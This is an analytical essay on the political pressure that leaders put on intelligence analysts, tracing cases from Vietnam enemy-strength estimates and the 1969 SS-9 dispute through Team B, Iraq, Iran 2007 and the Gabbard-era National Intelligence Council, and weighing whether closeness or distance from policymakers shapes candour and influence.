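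Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had concluded from captured documents that the enemy might be twice as numerous as the American military command in Vietnam believed. That would explain how the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas in the South, kept fighting despite their losses. In June the Office of National Estimates, in Sherman Kent's last year as its head, drafted an estimate that put enemy strength at 460,000 to 570,000. The Pentagon's analysts held to 296,000. The two sides disagreed largely about whom to count. The military left out the Vietcong's political organisers and its village self-defence groups, which it regarded as untrained civilians. Adams wanted to include both, and reckoned that part-time fighters laid the booby traps that caused a fifth of American casualties.

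George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, suggested listing the military and the part-time forces separately. In August both sides submitted figures on that basis:

| Group | Military command | CIA |
|---|---|---|
| North Vietnamese regulars and full-time Vietcong units | 121,000 | 121,000 |
| Administrative troops | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Village self-defence forces | 120,000 | 120,000 |
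| Political organisers | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 431,000 | 491,000 |

Their estimates now differed by only 60,000, and both put the self-defence forces and organisers at 210,000. They then fought over whether to print the 210,000 figure.

When the two sides met in Saigon in September, the military refused any total above 300,000. Carver cabled Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, that the officers were "stonewalling, obviously under orders" from General William Westmoreland, the American commander. Carver gave way after receiving a cable from Helms, whose text was still secret when Rovner wrote. Helms later said he did not recall ordering this, but that Carver knew he wanted the two sides to agree on figures and did not care what the figures were.

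The final estimate put enemy strength at 223,000 to 248,000. It gave no figure for the part-time forces and had no footnote recording the CIA's disagreement, although such footnotes were routine. But the drafters included part-time fighters in the enemy's losses, which they put at 170,000. Those losses suggest an enemy near collapse if its force was 223,000, but a long war if it was 431,000, the military's own total in August.

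Several people applied the pressure. Robert Komer, the Johnson aide who ran the campaign to win over the Vietnamese countryside, complained that the CIA's count would produce a "politically unacceptable total". When the CIA's George Allen questioned the official numbers, Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told him, "I'm sorry you won't support your president." General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, explained the military's motive in a cable, writing that the command had been projecting an image of success and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher figure. Rovner found no evidence that Johnson himself pressed anyone.

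James Wirtz, another political scientist, denies that this was politicization. He thinks the CIA's methods were shoddy and its count largely wrong, and that the White House was patient in allowing months of conferences on a subject that traditionally belonged to the military. Rovner answers that officials who only wanted a sound estimate would have accepted the August compromise. Rovner's argument is stronger, because even if Adams counted badly, that would not explain why the final text omitted a figure both sides agreed on, or why the CIA's dissent disappeared from it.

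It is harder to say whether closeness played a part. Helms attended Johnson's Tuesday lunches, where the president and a few advisers discussed the war, whereas John McCone, the director in 1964, had a cold relationship with Johnson. Officials ignored McCone's analysts and pressed Helms's, as the personal version of the proximity hypothesis predicts. But commitment to the war and opposition to it had also grown between 1964 and 1967, so these two cases cannot show whether closeness or those changes explain the difference.

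Rovner finds better evidence in a secret memorandum that Helms sent to Johnson on 11 September 1967, three days before Carver gave way in Saigon. It concluded that the risks of losing in Vietnam were probably more limited than officials had usually argued. That conclusion was at least as unwelcome as the count of enemy forces, and Helms gave it to the same president in the same week, yet nobody pressed him to change it. The obvious difference is that the administration planned to use the count in public, while the memorandum stayed secret.

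Rovner concentrates on the CIA, but the military's own intelligence officers were closer to the people running the war, and their story fits the proximity hypothesis fairly well. In May their chief in Vietnam, General Joseph McChristian, had put the enemy at about 500,000. By his account, Westmoreland told him that sending the figure to Washington would "create a political bombshell". Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran the count, told Adams that he thought the CIA was basically right. These officers worked for the commander whose success they were measuring, and the studies that supported the higher figure never left his headquarters. Westmoreland stopped his own staff with a few remarks, while the pressure on the CIA took months and left a record of angry cables.

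### The SS-9 missile, 1969

President Nixon kept the CIA at a distance but did not leave it alone, which suggests that closeness is not the main cause of politicization. He thought the agency was full of north-eastern liberals, suspected it had helped John F. Kennedy beat him in 1960, and planned to shut its director, Richard Helms, out of National Security Council meetings. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, filtered what the agency sent and built up his own sources of analysis.

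In March 1969 Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of interceptors to protect America's land-based Minuteman missiles from a Soviet attack. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, justified it by pointing to the SS-9, a heavy Soviet missile. He told senators that the Soviet Union had 200 of them and would have 500 by 1975, and that there was "no question" that it wanted to be able to destroy the American missiles in a first strike. His claim was plausible only if each SS-9 could carry several warheads and aim them at separate targets.

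The CIA's specialists believed that the SS-9 released its warheads without aiming them separately. They also thought it was much less accurate than the Pentagon did. The agencies had already estimated that half of its warheads would land within 0.5 to 0.75 nautical miles of the target. The administration assumed 0.25 miles by the mid-1970s, a figure it had borrowed from a new American missile. The analysts thought Soviet leaders were struggling just to keep level with the United States.

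In the spring, Kissinger repeatedly told intelligence officials that they were undermining the president, and asked whether they meant to argue with him. In August, an assistant to Laird asked Helms to remove a paragraph from the draft of that year's estimate. The paragraph called it "highly unlikely" that the Soviet Union would try to achieve a first-strike capability, which the assistant said "contradicted the public position of the Secretary". Laird then demanded the change himself, and Helms deleted the paragraph. In the final version, the analysts declined to estimate how far the Soviet build-up might go, and added that Soviet leaders would like to have a "substantial edge". Helms later wrote that not one of his analysts or weapons specialists agreed with the Pentagon. The first definite Soviet deployment of a long-range missile with separately aimed warheads came in 1975.

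This is the strongest evidence in the study that distance does not protect advisers. Helms was not personally close to the president, and his agency was separate from the policy departments and based outside Washington, yet Laird got the change he wanted. Distance did not make Helms independent, because Nixon could still dismiss him, and after Helms testified to the Senate, word spread that Kissinger was about to ask for his dismissal. Helms later gave another reason for yielding, saying he did not want to stake the agency's whole position on one issue. That is soft politicization, and an adviser with a guaranteed job might yield for the same reason.

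The timing fits the oversell model less well than the rest of the story does. Nixon had committed himself to Safeguard, and the Senate was so divided that on 6 August the vice president had to break a 50–50 tie to save the program's initial funding. But the fight over the paragraph peaked in late August, after the vote. Rovner's explanation is that the administration still needed money for the later stages. That may well be right, though Laird may also have disliked seeing his subordinates contradict him.

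### Team B, 1976

In May 1976 the Ford administration let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, examine the secret evidence on Soviet forces and write a rival to the intelligence agencies' annual estimate. Its members were well-known hardliners. President Ford had resisted earlier conservative requests for such a review, but by 1976 he faced a challenge from the right wing of the Republican Party and had publicly abandoned détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. Rovner thinks he authorised the panel as a gesture to conservatives.

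Team B accused the agencies of years of analytical errors that had led them to underestimate Soviet strength and misread Soviet aims. In Rovner's view, the estimate that followed was much more alarming than it would otherwise have been. Rovner classes the case as indirect politicization because Ford and his senior advisers did not tell the analysts what to write, but had been warned about the panel's purpose and did nothing to keep it neutral.

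Rovner uses the 1976 case to test the effects of organisational closeness and dependence, because the agencies were closer to policymakers and more dependent on them than in 1969. A 1973 reorganisation had replaced the Office of National Estimates with officers chosen for their ability to work closely with policymakers. Congress was also investigating the CIA for illegal spying at home and plots abroad, so the agency badly needed the president's protection. Yet the pressure was milder in 1976, when it should have been harsher if closeness or dependence determined how hard leaders push. Rovner attributes this to Ford being less committed to the hardliners' view and hoping to revive arms control after the election.

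This result depends on measuring the pressure rather than its effect. Laird's demand got one paragraph removed, whereas Team B shifted an entire estimate without anyone in the White House having to ask. A president may be able to get a different answer from a weak and closely connected agency without pressing for it openly.

Whether Team B corrupted the estimate is also disputed. Team B's defenders argue that the agencies had failed to take the Soviet build-up seriously and needed an outside challenge. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence, calls the affair "balanced politicization". Outside challenges have some merit, and the analysts of 1962 might have done better on Cuba if they had faced one. But choosing critics who all lean the same way is a poor way to correct errors, because analysts can predict the verdict before the panel meets.

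### Iraq in Washington and London, 2002–2003

The Iraq case is most relevant to organisational closeness, because British intelligence officers work much more closely with policy officials than American officers do. American agencies, however, depended more on their president, because they needed his protection from critics who blamed them for failing to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Rovner finds that leaders in both countries pressed for more certain and more frightening assessments.

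He retells the case in *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. According to the essay, analysts in both countries already suspected that Iraq had kept a small quantity of banned weapons, but until mid-2002 they were frank about how little they knew. United Nations inspectors had left in 1998, so the analysts mostly had to guess what weapons Iraq had from its presumed intentions. Agencies disagreed, and leaders did not seem to mind. That summer, as the governments began to make a public case against Saddam Hussein, officials started asking analysts the same questions over and over.

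The American estimate of October 2002 differed from earlier ones in ways that new evidence doesn't explain. It put Iraq's stock of chemical weapons at 100 to 500 tons, when no previous estimate had gone above 100. The analysts took the upper figure from the size of the stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War. They also stated definitely, for the first time, that Iraq had biological weapons. Their judgement that Iraq could produce such weapons without foreign help was based on a defector with questionable motives and an article in a scientific journal. Three days later the CIA released a public version that omitted phrases such as "we judge" and showed little of the disagreement between agencies.

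In Britain, Tony Blair's government published a dossier in September 2002, and the prime minister told Parliament that the intelligence behind it was "extensive, detailed, and authoritative", though it was thin. Daniel Pruce, who worked in Blair's communications office, had suggested issuing the text in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee because that would make it "more interesting to the media". His remark nearly summarises the oversell model, but it shows that officials wanted to use the committee's authority, not that they had changed its members' minds.

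The pressure may have done its greatest damage after the agencies had published their conclusions. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported no sign of a revived weapons programme, but neither country's agencies seriously reconsidered. They would have had to admit error in public. Meanwhile the CIA's European division was trying to follow up reports from Iraq's foreign minister, who had said through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological weapons plants. The CIA was supposed to be at a distance from policy, but when one of the division's officers asked for a meeting at headquarters to discuss the reports, someone there refused and told him that it was no longer about intelligence but about "regime change".

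### The inquiries, Rovner and Pillar

The official inquiries mostly rejected the charge of political pressure. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that officials had tried to pressure analysts into changing their judgements on Iraq's weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb agreed in March 2005, but added that analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage them to doubt the accepted view. In Britain, Lord Butler's review found no deliberate distortion, but criticised the government for failing to make clear in the dossier how limited the evidence was.

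Rovner (2012) argues the opposite in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*. He holds that the flawed estimates resulted from "a complete collapse in intelligence-policy relations" and that policy pressure preceded them. He relies less than the inquiries did on what analysts said about themselves and more on how their texts changed. Within months, the same agencies became markedly more certain with much the same evidence.

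Pillar, who was the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, explains how the inquiries could have missed what Rovner describes. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2006, he objected that investigators had essentially asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, a question that would reveal only the crudest attempts at pressure. Analysts knew well before the invasion that the administration was heading for war and which findings it would welcome. In his account, much of the harm came from the requests they received. Officials kept asking for material on Iraq's supposed links to al-Qaeda, and answering took up much of the analysts' time, even though they doubted there was much of a link.

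Pillar's explanation is plausible but very hard to refute. If analysts may have yielded to pressure without knowing it, neither their denials nor anyone else's would be evidence against him. He also had a professional interest in showing that his colleagues had been under pressure rather than merely wrong.

The text itself is better evidence. The belief that Iraq had some weapons was older than the campaign for war, so pressure in 2002 cannot have created it. The historian Richard Aldrich, whom FPRI quotes, describes "almost an ideological conviction" among British analysts that all militarist dictators want such weapons. The belief was probably an honest mistake. The jump to 500 tons and the missing caveats need a different explanation. Pressure is a good candidate, and fear of missing another threat is another possibility. American analysts had good reason for that fear after September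 2001, and they might have shifted towards the worst case even without pressure from the White House.

### The bureau inside the State Department

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) has less distance from policy than the CIA, because the secretary of state is both its boss and its main customer. Yet in the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, it refused to join the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Its analysts wrote that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case. The CIA believed that the aluminium tubes Iraq had been trying to buy were for enriching uranium, but INR's analysts thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets. After the invasion, American inspectors found no nuclear programme.

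INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, had behaved similarly in 1969. After Helms, who led the CIA, deleted the paragraph on Soviet intentions from the estimate, INR put it back as a footnote, even though INR was inside a policy department and the CIA was a separate agency.

Any agency that took part in a national estimate could record a dissent in a footnote, which gave INR some protection. But this right helps only if someone is willing to use it, and the CIA, which also had it, did not use it in 1967. In 1969, according to several of Rovner's sources, INR's outgoing director, Thomas Hughes, wrote the footnote, though it formally appeared under his acting successor's name. An official about to leave has less to fear from an angry defense secretary. Lord Butler wanted a British intelligence chairman to be in his last post for the same reason.

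INR may also have been helped by serving a principal with less at stake in the policy. Laird and the Pentagon were promoting Safeguard, so the State Department had less to lose if INR contradicted them. In 2002 the strongest advocates of war were in the White House and the Pentagon, while Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was among the most cautious members of the cabinet. INR's analysts could therefore work closely with Powell without facing the same wish for a particular answer. If this is the main explanation, INR's record is weak evidence of how an adviser would fare beside a principal who had staked his career on the policy.

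The bureau's obscurity probably helped too. The administration wanted the CIA's name behind its case because the public had heard of the CIA. A small bureau's dissent in a classified document did little harm to the appearance of unity, especially once the public version played down the disagreements. On the oversell model, leaders have no reason to silence advisers the public will never hear.

INR relied on centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department, who thought the tubes poorly suited to enriching uranium. The department nevertheless accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, so technical knowledge alone does not explain INR's broader dissent. INR did not dissent from the main conclusions on chemical and biological weapons, presumably because its analysts believed them, but those conclusions also proved wrong. Its record in 2002 is therefore good evidence that close advisers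 can be candid, but weaker evidence that they judge more accurately than others.

### What the comparison cannot show

Rovner says that his cases include almost all the major American incidents of politicization in four decades. This makes the study thorough, but it also means that he chose most of the cases because something had gone wrong. Only the case of Vietnam in 1964 involved no politicization. Testing whether public commitment and strong opposition reliably lead to pressure on analysts would also require cases in which a leader had made a public commitment, faced strong opposition and disagreed with his analysts, but left them alone. There may be many such cases, but historians have little reason to write about them.

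The selection especially biases the test against the proximity hypothesis. As Rovner describes it, the hypothesis holds that closeness works partly through "subconscious osmosis", in which analysts come to share policymakers' views without anyone pushing them. That process would produce no angry cables or scandal, so a study of known scandals will find leaders who had to force a change but will tend to miss advisers who had already made it without pressure. Rovner's cases show that distance does not stop a determined leader from pressing advisers, but they don't show that closeness is harmless.

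These cases also do not test protected advisers, because the president or prime minister could remove the head of every agency that came under pressure. Rovner's test of dependence compares more vulnerable agencies with less vulnerable ones, but all of them had something to lose. The agencies of 1976 were more vulnerable than those of 1969 and came under milder pressure, but that is little evidence of how leaders would treat an adviser they could not dismiss.

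Scholars also disagree about what should count as politicization. In SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, a 2014 interview, Rovner complains that some people apply the term to any overlap between intelligence and policy, while others dismiss the charge because they assume the two can't be separated. His own tests are stricter, but he still has to judge which methods are normal and when a lack of doubt is suspicious, and he does so knowing how each case ended.

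Honest error is the hardest explanation to rule out. In all these disputes except perhaps Iraq, the side that wanted the change had a respectable argument. The military had reasons for leaving village militias out of a count of soldiers, and the Pentagon could point to the agencies' earlier failure to foresee the growth of the Soviet missile force. A changed conclusion therefore does not by itself prove pressure. The best evidence is a draft, followed by a demand and then a rewritten text, with a witness who says that the analysts had not changed their minds. All of this evidence exists for the SS-9 case, and most of it for Vietnam. For Team B there is a rewritten text but no demand, and on Iraq the people who would have made the demand still deny doing so.

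## Historical cases: does distance cost advisers a hearing?

Officials probably ignore intelligence estimates much more often than they press for changes to them, but neglect is harder to study because it leaves almost no record, whereas forcing a change leaves drafts and angry cables. The CIA's history provides a rough test of whether distance causes neglect, because the agency stayed separate from the policy departments and did much the same job under presidents who used it very differently.

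### The same agency under four presidents

Eisenhower regularly used the CIA's estimates in his decisions through scheduled National Security Council meetings. Kennedy worked more informally, and the estimates often came too late. Johnson ignored unwelcome estimates on Vietnam in 1964, and Nixon and Kissinger largely bypassed the agency.

McCone ran the agency from the same office under both Kennedy and Johnson, but he had access to Kennedy and was on cold terms with Johnson. The agency's move to suburban Virginia in the early 1960s might explain one lasting drop in influence, but it cannot explain changes that came after the move.

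Distance also includes how rarely adviser and principal meet, and the principal largely decides that. Nixon, for example, planned to shut Helms out of council meetings because he already distrusted the CIA. Because principals push away people they don't want to hear, a comparison of close and distant advisers will tend to show that principals ignore the distant ones more, even if distance itself does no harm.

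Vietnam allows a somewhat better comparison, since Johnson received similar news under two directors with very different access to him. In June 1964, under McCone, Kent's office advised that the loss of South Vietnam and Laos would probably not bring down the rest of the region quickly, except perhaps Cambodia. This contradicted the "domino" argument for fighting, but the policy did not change. In September 1967 Helms, a regular guest at Johnson's Tuesday lunches, sent him the secret memorandum that played down the risks of losing the war. Johnson went on fighting. Helms's access let him put an unwelcome paper in the president's hands, but there is little sign that it did more. The comparison is unfair to Helms in one respect, because by 1967 Johnson had nearly half a million troops in Vietnam and changing his mind would have taken far more than in 1964.

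Nixon had a better reason to discount the CIA than its distance from the White House. From 1965 to 1970 the agency's economists argued with colleagues elsewhere over whether North Vietnam was shipping arms through Sihanoukville, a port in officially neutral Cambodia. Even as signs to the contrary accumulated, the economists insisted that Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, would not allow it. In mid-1970 the officers who had overthrown Sihanouk gave Washington proof of the shipments. Warner (2019), in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*, reports that Nixon suspected deliberate slanting, and that the CIA's own history of the episode partly supports his suspicion. Some of the analysts had believed that the American military wanted to widen the war into Cambodia, and they were determined not to give it an excuse.

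Nixon brought his distrust with him into office, and Sihanoukville confirmed it. In June 1969, a year before the proof about Sihanoukville arrived, he complained to intelligence officers that people used intelligence "to support conclusions, rather than to arrive at conclusions". Kissinger had a more general reason for discounting pessimistic analysis. He believed that hopeful predictions could badly damage analysts if they turned out wrong, whereas analysts "ran few risks in making pessimistic forecasts". A principal who believes this will discount bad news however close or distant the adviser is.

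The presidents' habits seem to explain most of the difference between Eisenhower and Kennedy. Unwelcome content better explains Johnson's neglect. In Nixon's case, suspicion of the analysts' motives mattered at least as much as unwelcome content. Physical distance explains little in any of these cases, though four presidents are too few to rule out an effect.

### A step that officials have already taken

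Marrin, who stated the proximity hypothesis, has also offered an explanation of why policymakers neglect analysis in which distance matters much less. He argued in 2017 that strategic intelligence has limited influence on American foreign policy because it duplicates the assessment policymakers do themselves as they make policy. If the analysts agree with them, the analysis is redundant, and if the analysts disagree, policymakers prefer their own interpretation. Analysis can supplement their assessment but seldom replaces it.

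Senior officials have some grounds for this preference. Rovner points out that they have their own networks of people who supply information and advice. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an experienced official may also have known foreign counterparts for years, while the judgement he is given is unsigned and comes from a junior analyst through a process he does not understand. Analysts can still help decision-makers find and organise facts, the essay argues.

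If Marrin is right, advisers gain influence by knowing something the principal does not, or by giving their advice before the principal has decided. Eisenhower's system ensured early advice by making the intelligence estimate part of the decision. Warner credits Marrin with noticing that scholars often assume policymakers consult formal intelligence before they decide. If policymakers have usually decided already, working near them does not help an analyst whose paper arrives late.

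There is some evidence that closer contact did not help. *The State of Strategic Intelligence*, an article published by the CIA, argues that the American government's production and use of strategic intelligence fell to "egregiously low levels" in the decade and a half after the Cold War. During those years, Gates's reforms and the commissions of the 1990s were pushing analysts towards policymakers. This is one writer's judgement, and even if it is correct, closer contact may have won analysts a hearing on officials' immediate questions while leaving them no time for larger ones.

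Marrin's account does not easily explain the differences between presidents, since Eisenhower also made his own assessments and still used the estimates. It may also understate the effect of analysts agreeing with an official. An official who is 60% sure of a plan might hold back until he learns that the analysts agree, in which case their "redundant" report decided the matter. An official's own view may also rest on intelligence he read months earlier and has forgotten reading.

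### Softening the news

An adviser who expects a principal to reject bad news may try to make it easier to accept. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, defends some of this. He asks what is wrong with "a decision simply not to poke a policymaker in the eye" if stating a negative finding bluntly is certain to provoke anger and rejection. He also thinks that some tailoring is unavoidable and, as Warner quotes him, that it is good to package assessments in ways that "effectively engage policymakers' concerns". But he says policy preferences "must never determine intelligence judgments".

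Betts's case for packaging therefore supports changing how analysts present their conclusions, but not the conclusions themselves, though the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose that analysts give a peace plan one chance in five. They could open with the two conditions that would improve its chances and give the odds in the next paragraph. An official who reads that paper still learns that the plan will probably fail, which he wouldn't learn if they wrote only that the outcome "remains uncertain". A workable test is whether the reader comes away with the same probabilities as he would from the blunt version.

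Rovner, in *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*, objects to softening that would fail this test. His examples of soft politicization are toning down a conclusion and making several readings of the evidence look equally plausible when they are not. Betts would presumably reject the second as well. They disagree more over whether an adviser should avoid some disputes. An intelligence chief deals with the same president on dozens of subjects, and one who uses up the president's goodwill on Iran may have none left for China. Rovner understands why a chief would be tempted to yield, but he finds little evidence that yielding works.

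His main case is Helms, whose story can be followed before and after he made a concession. In 1969 Senator J. William Fulbright complained at a hearing that what Helms had told him in closed session about Soviet missiles did not sound like what Defense Secretary Laird was saying. Helms later deleted the paragraph that Laird objected to and appeared before Congress beside Laird as a show of support. If this had earned any goodwill, Nixon's opinion of the agency should have improved over the following year. But in July 1970 Nixon was still telling his outside advisory board that analysts slanted their reports, and he wanted anyone who did so deliberately fired. The White House increasingly excluded Helms's agency from high-level discussions. Nixon removed Helms in 1972, and the board that had approved the estimates ceased to exist in 1973.

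Nixon complained that the CIA slanted its findings to suit its own politics. The concession may have been useless because slanting one finding to suit his politics gave him no reason to trust the others, though Rovner does not give this explanation.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Helms had refused to delete the paragraph. He kept his job for three years after word spread that Kissinger wanted him out, and perhaps the deletion was the reason. But his analysts still held the judgement he removed, so he broke both Betts's rule and Rovner's. The case is therefore evidence against changing conclusions to keep access, but it provides little evidence about packaging.

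Rovner's other case is George Tenet, who ran the CIA before the Iraq war. Tenet knew of his analysts' doubts but chose to declassify intelligence that matched President Bush's description of Iraq as a "grave and gathering danger". After the invasion turned up no weapons of mass destruction, the White House blamed the analysts anyway, and Tenet resigned in 2004. An adviser who plays down doubts relies on the principal being right, even though his own evidence suggests otherwise.

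Betts's argument is strongest on minor issues, where an adviser gives up little by staying quiet. The Soviet missile force and Iraq's weapons were both major issues, so neither case tests the argument where it is strongest. The two cases do suggest that advisers may overrate the danger of candour. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in a footnote in 1969 and again in 2002, and the bureau survived both times, although neither footnote changed the policy.

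Rovner (2016), in *Will Team Trump Politicize Intelligence?*, adds that the damage to trust can last years or decades, because officials come to see analysts as obstructive and analysts see officials as bullies. His example is Iraq, and a 2007 dispute over Iran gives the claim some support.

### The 2007 estimate on Iran

Late in 2007 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, though it was still enriching uranium. The Bush administration was then trying to get other governments to put pressure on Iran. According to Warner, Bush thought the evidence was valid but the wording exaggerated Iran's restraint. He expected someone to leak the estimate, so he ordered its declassification to start containing the diplomatic damage early.

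Publication gave the analysts an influence they could not have had in private. Advisers normally have influence only if the principal believes them, but here it was enough that other people did. Foreign governments, Congress and the public had read that the weapons programme had stopped, and Bush would have had to explain to them why he was attacking it. He wrote in his memoirs that the estimate had tied his hands on military action. That explanation is also convenient for a president who was already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and might have decided against a third war anyway. Still, principals rarely admit that advisers they disagreed with limited what they could do.

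The analysts lost some of Bush's trust as a result. He wondered whether they were trying so hard to avoid repeating their mistake on Iraq that they had underestimated Iran, and he wrote that he "certainly hoped" they weren't trying to influence policy. The first suspicion supports Rovner, because the overstated estimate of 2002 had pleased the White House when it appeared but gave the same president a reason to doubt a less welcome one five years later. An honest mistake in 2002 would have had the same effect, though, so soft politicization is not solely to blame. Rovner wrote in 2015 that nothing suggested Bush had disputed the Iran estimates. That is compatible with Warner's account if Bush objected only to the wording and the motives, but it makes the relationship sound easier than it was.

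The episode also supports Betts's argument, because Bush objected to the presentation. The analysts could have reported Iran's continuing enrichment first and the halt second without changing either judgement, though I doubt that newspapers would have written a different headline.

Published estimates have another drawback for the people who write them. Warner quotes Kenneth Lieberthal of the Brookings Institution, who thinks they "lend themselves to partisan political manipulation". A principal who sees opponents using his advisers' work against him may well conclude that the advisers are opponents too, even if they wrote it for him alone.

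### Washington since 2025

In January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office, his administration asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed a gang called Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, who passed on the request while working at the National Security Council, writes that the question came from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser. The question almost matched the legal condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, a wartime law that the administration later used to deport Venezuelans. The analysts did not give the answer the administration needed. The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* quotes the declassified version of their assessment, which states that Nicolás Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations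 in the United States.

Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, asked the analysts to "rethink" the assessment. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* rightly notes that officials can have legitimate reasons for requesting a new assessment, such as new evidence, as well as political ones. But by Curlee's account, Mike Collins, the council's acting chair, stood by the finding and lost his job for it. Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025) reports that Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, weeks after the assessment.

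Her office has given more than one reason. Lakeland Today's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials* reports that the office accused the two at the time of opposing Trump, without offering examples. According to Miami Herald's *Top US spy agencies feud over turf, mission*, an unnamed intelligence official told Reuters in June 2026 that the two had created a toxic workplace and had a history of politicizing intelligence, but supplied no evidence. The lack of evidence for any of these reasons makes Curlee's explanation more believable, though an employer can have several reasons for a dismissal.

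Curlee writes that the assessment undercut the administration's case in court. But it did not make the administration more cautious about Venezuela, and in January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas.

Gabbard gave an analysis of Iran that contradicted Trump's claim that the country had decided to build a nuclear weapon, and he replied, "I don't care what she said." Trump had chosen her himself, and she was a political ally. This suggests that being close to a president does not guarantee a hearing, but a loyal adviser does not necessarily have frequent contact with the president, and the episode does not show how often Trump listened to her in private.

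Betts, in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, describes the administration as moving from indifference to punishment over the summer of 2025. Punishment had in fact begun earlier, since Collins and Langan-Riekhof lost their posts in May. But he is right to treat it as the more serious problem, because it may deprive a president of the next warning, which analysts would still be free to write if he only ignored them.

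A leak made one of these disputes worse. After American forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency produced a preliminary, low-confidence assessment that the damage was smaller than Trump had claimed. The assessment leaked to the press, and the administration repudiated it. Curlee writes that the administration fired the agency's director over such assessments. Betts wants fewer leaks, so that analysts and officials can argue in private. Fewer leaks would have spared the agency some trouble, and Helms's secret memorandum of 1967 suggests that presidents tolerate unwelcome findings that nobody else will read. But secrecy would also remove the outside audience that gave the 2007 estimate its influence.

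Gabbard then moved the National Intelligence Council from the CIA to her own headquarters. Her spokesperson said the aim was to end politicization. The move brought the council closer to the director, who advises the president, and further from the CIA analysts who wrote much of its work. The CIA cut back its contributions, and by June 2026 it and Gabbard's office were operating largely as two separate analytical bodies, according to the Miami Herald's sources. Those sources mostly blame a wider feud over a Gabbard task force that wanted CIA files, so the relocation was probably not the main cause.

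The move also did not lead Gabbard to use the council more. An American official quoted in NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, a Reuters report from November 2026, said that she "did not utilise" it. Five current and former officials said that none of its assessments had focused on the war with Iran, which had begun in February. An official in the director's office replied that the council's output was close to "historic trendlines", which may be true of the total even if no assessment focused on the war. Gabbard brought the advisers closer and apparently listened to them less, which fits poorly with the claim that distant advisers are heard less. But she had also dismissed their leaders, so distance was not the only thing that changed.

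The office has changed hands twice since. Pulte, the acting director, removed roughly 50 career and political staff in less than a week in June 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (2026). Jay Clayton took over in August. Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (2026) describes sweeping changes by Clayton to undo his two predecessors' work. He has resumed briefings to Congress on threats to elections, and officials say he values the council. But he needs other agencies to supply its analysts. In late November the CIA was still reluctant to lend the council staff, and Clayton was struggling to find analysts, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026).

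How much of a hearing analysts got before the war with Iran is unclear. Curlee writes that the White House seemed blindsided when Tehran proved willing to close the Strait of Hormuz and the regime outlived its supreme leader, and she blames the treatment of analysts. But she has her own grievance, having said that the National Security Council fired her for being transgender, and she does not show what warnings the analysts had written. The president may have ignored good warnings, or frightened analysts may never have sent them. Three officials told Reuters that some analysts now take care not to contradict the White House. In the same report, Curlee said that analysts "still do the work" but that the White House has made them irrelevant. Both can happen in one agency, and secure jobs might lead analysts to write warnings but would not get the president to read them.

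### What a principal can do with an unwelcome adviser

These cases reveal four main options for a principal who dislikes what an adviser reports.

| Option | Examples | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the finding | Johnson on Vietnam in 1964; Trump on Iran in 2025 | An outside audience that has read it |
| Replace the adviser | Nixon and Helms in 1972; Gabbard and the council's leaders in 2025 | Secure tenure |
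| Relocate the adviser | The council's move to Gabbard's headquarters | A charter that fixes the adviser's place and staff |
| Consult a rival | Team B in 1976; Kissinger's own sources under Nixon | Very little |

Ignoring an adviser is usually a president's easiest option. Nixon could have dismissed Helms on his first day in office, but he bypassed him for nearly four years before doing so. Presidents could remove every agency head in these cases and often ignored them anyway, so protection from removal cannot have caused the neglect. The cases don't show how a president would treat an adviser he could not remove. Without the option of dismissal, he might make more use of the other three.

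Once successors have watched a colleague lose her job over a finding, the principal can no longer tell whether they agree with him or fear him, and even their good news becomes less credible. Betts suggests giving the heads of the intelligence community and the CIA fixed terms, like the FBI director's, so that they would not leave with each administration. A fixed term gives weaker protection than tenure. Trump, for example, dismissed FBI director James Comey in the fourth year of a ten-year term. Curlee proposes that Congress demand written notice whenever someone removes the council's chair. This would not stop a determined director, but Congress would know about the dismissal.

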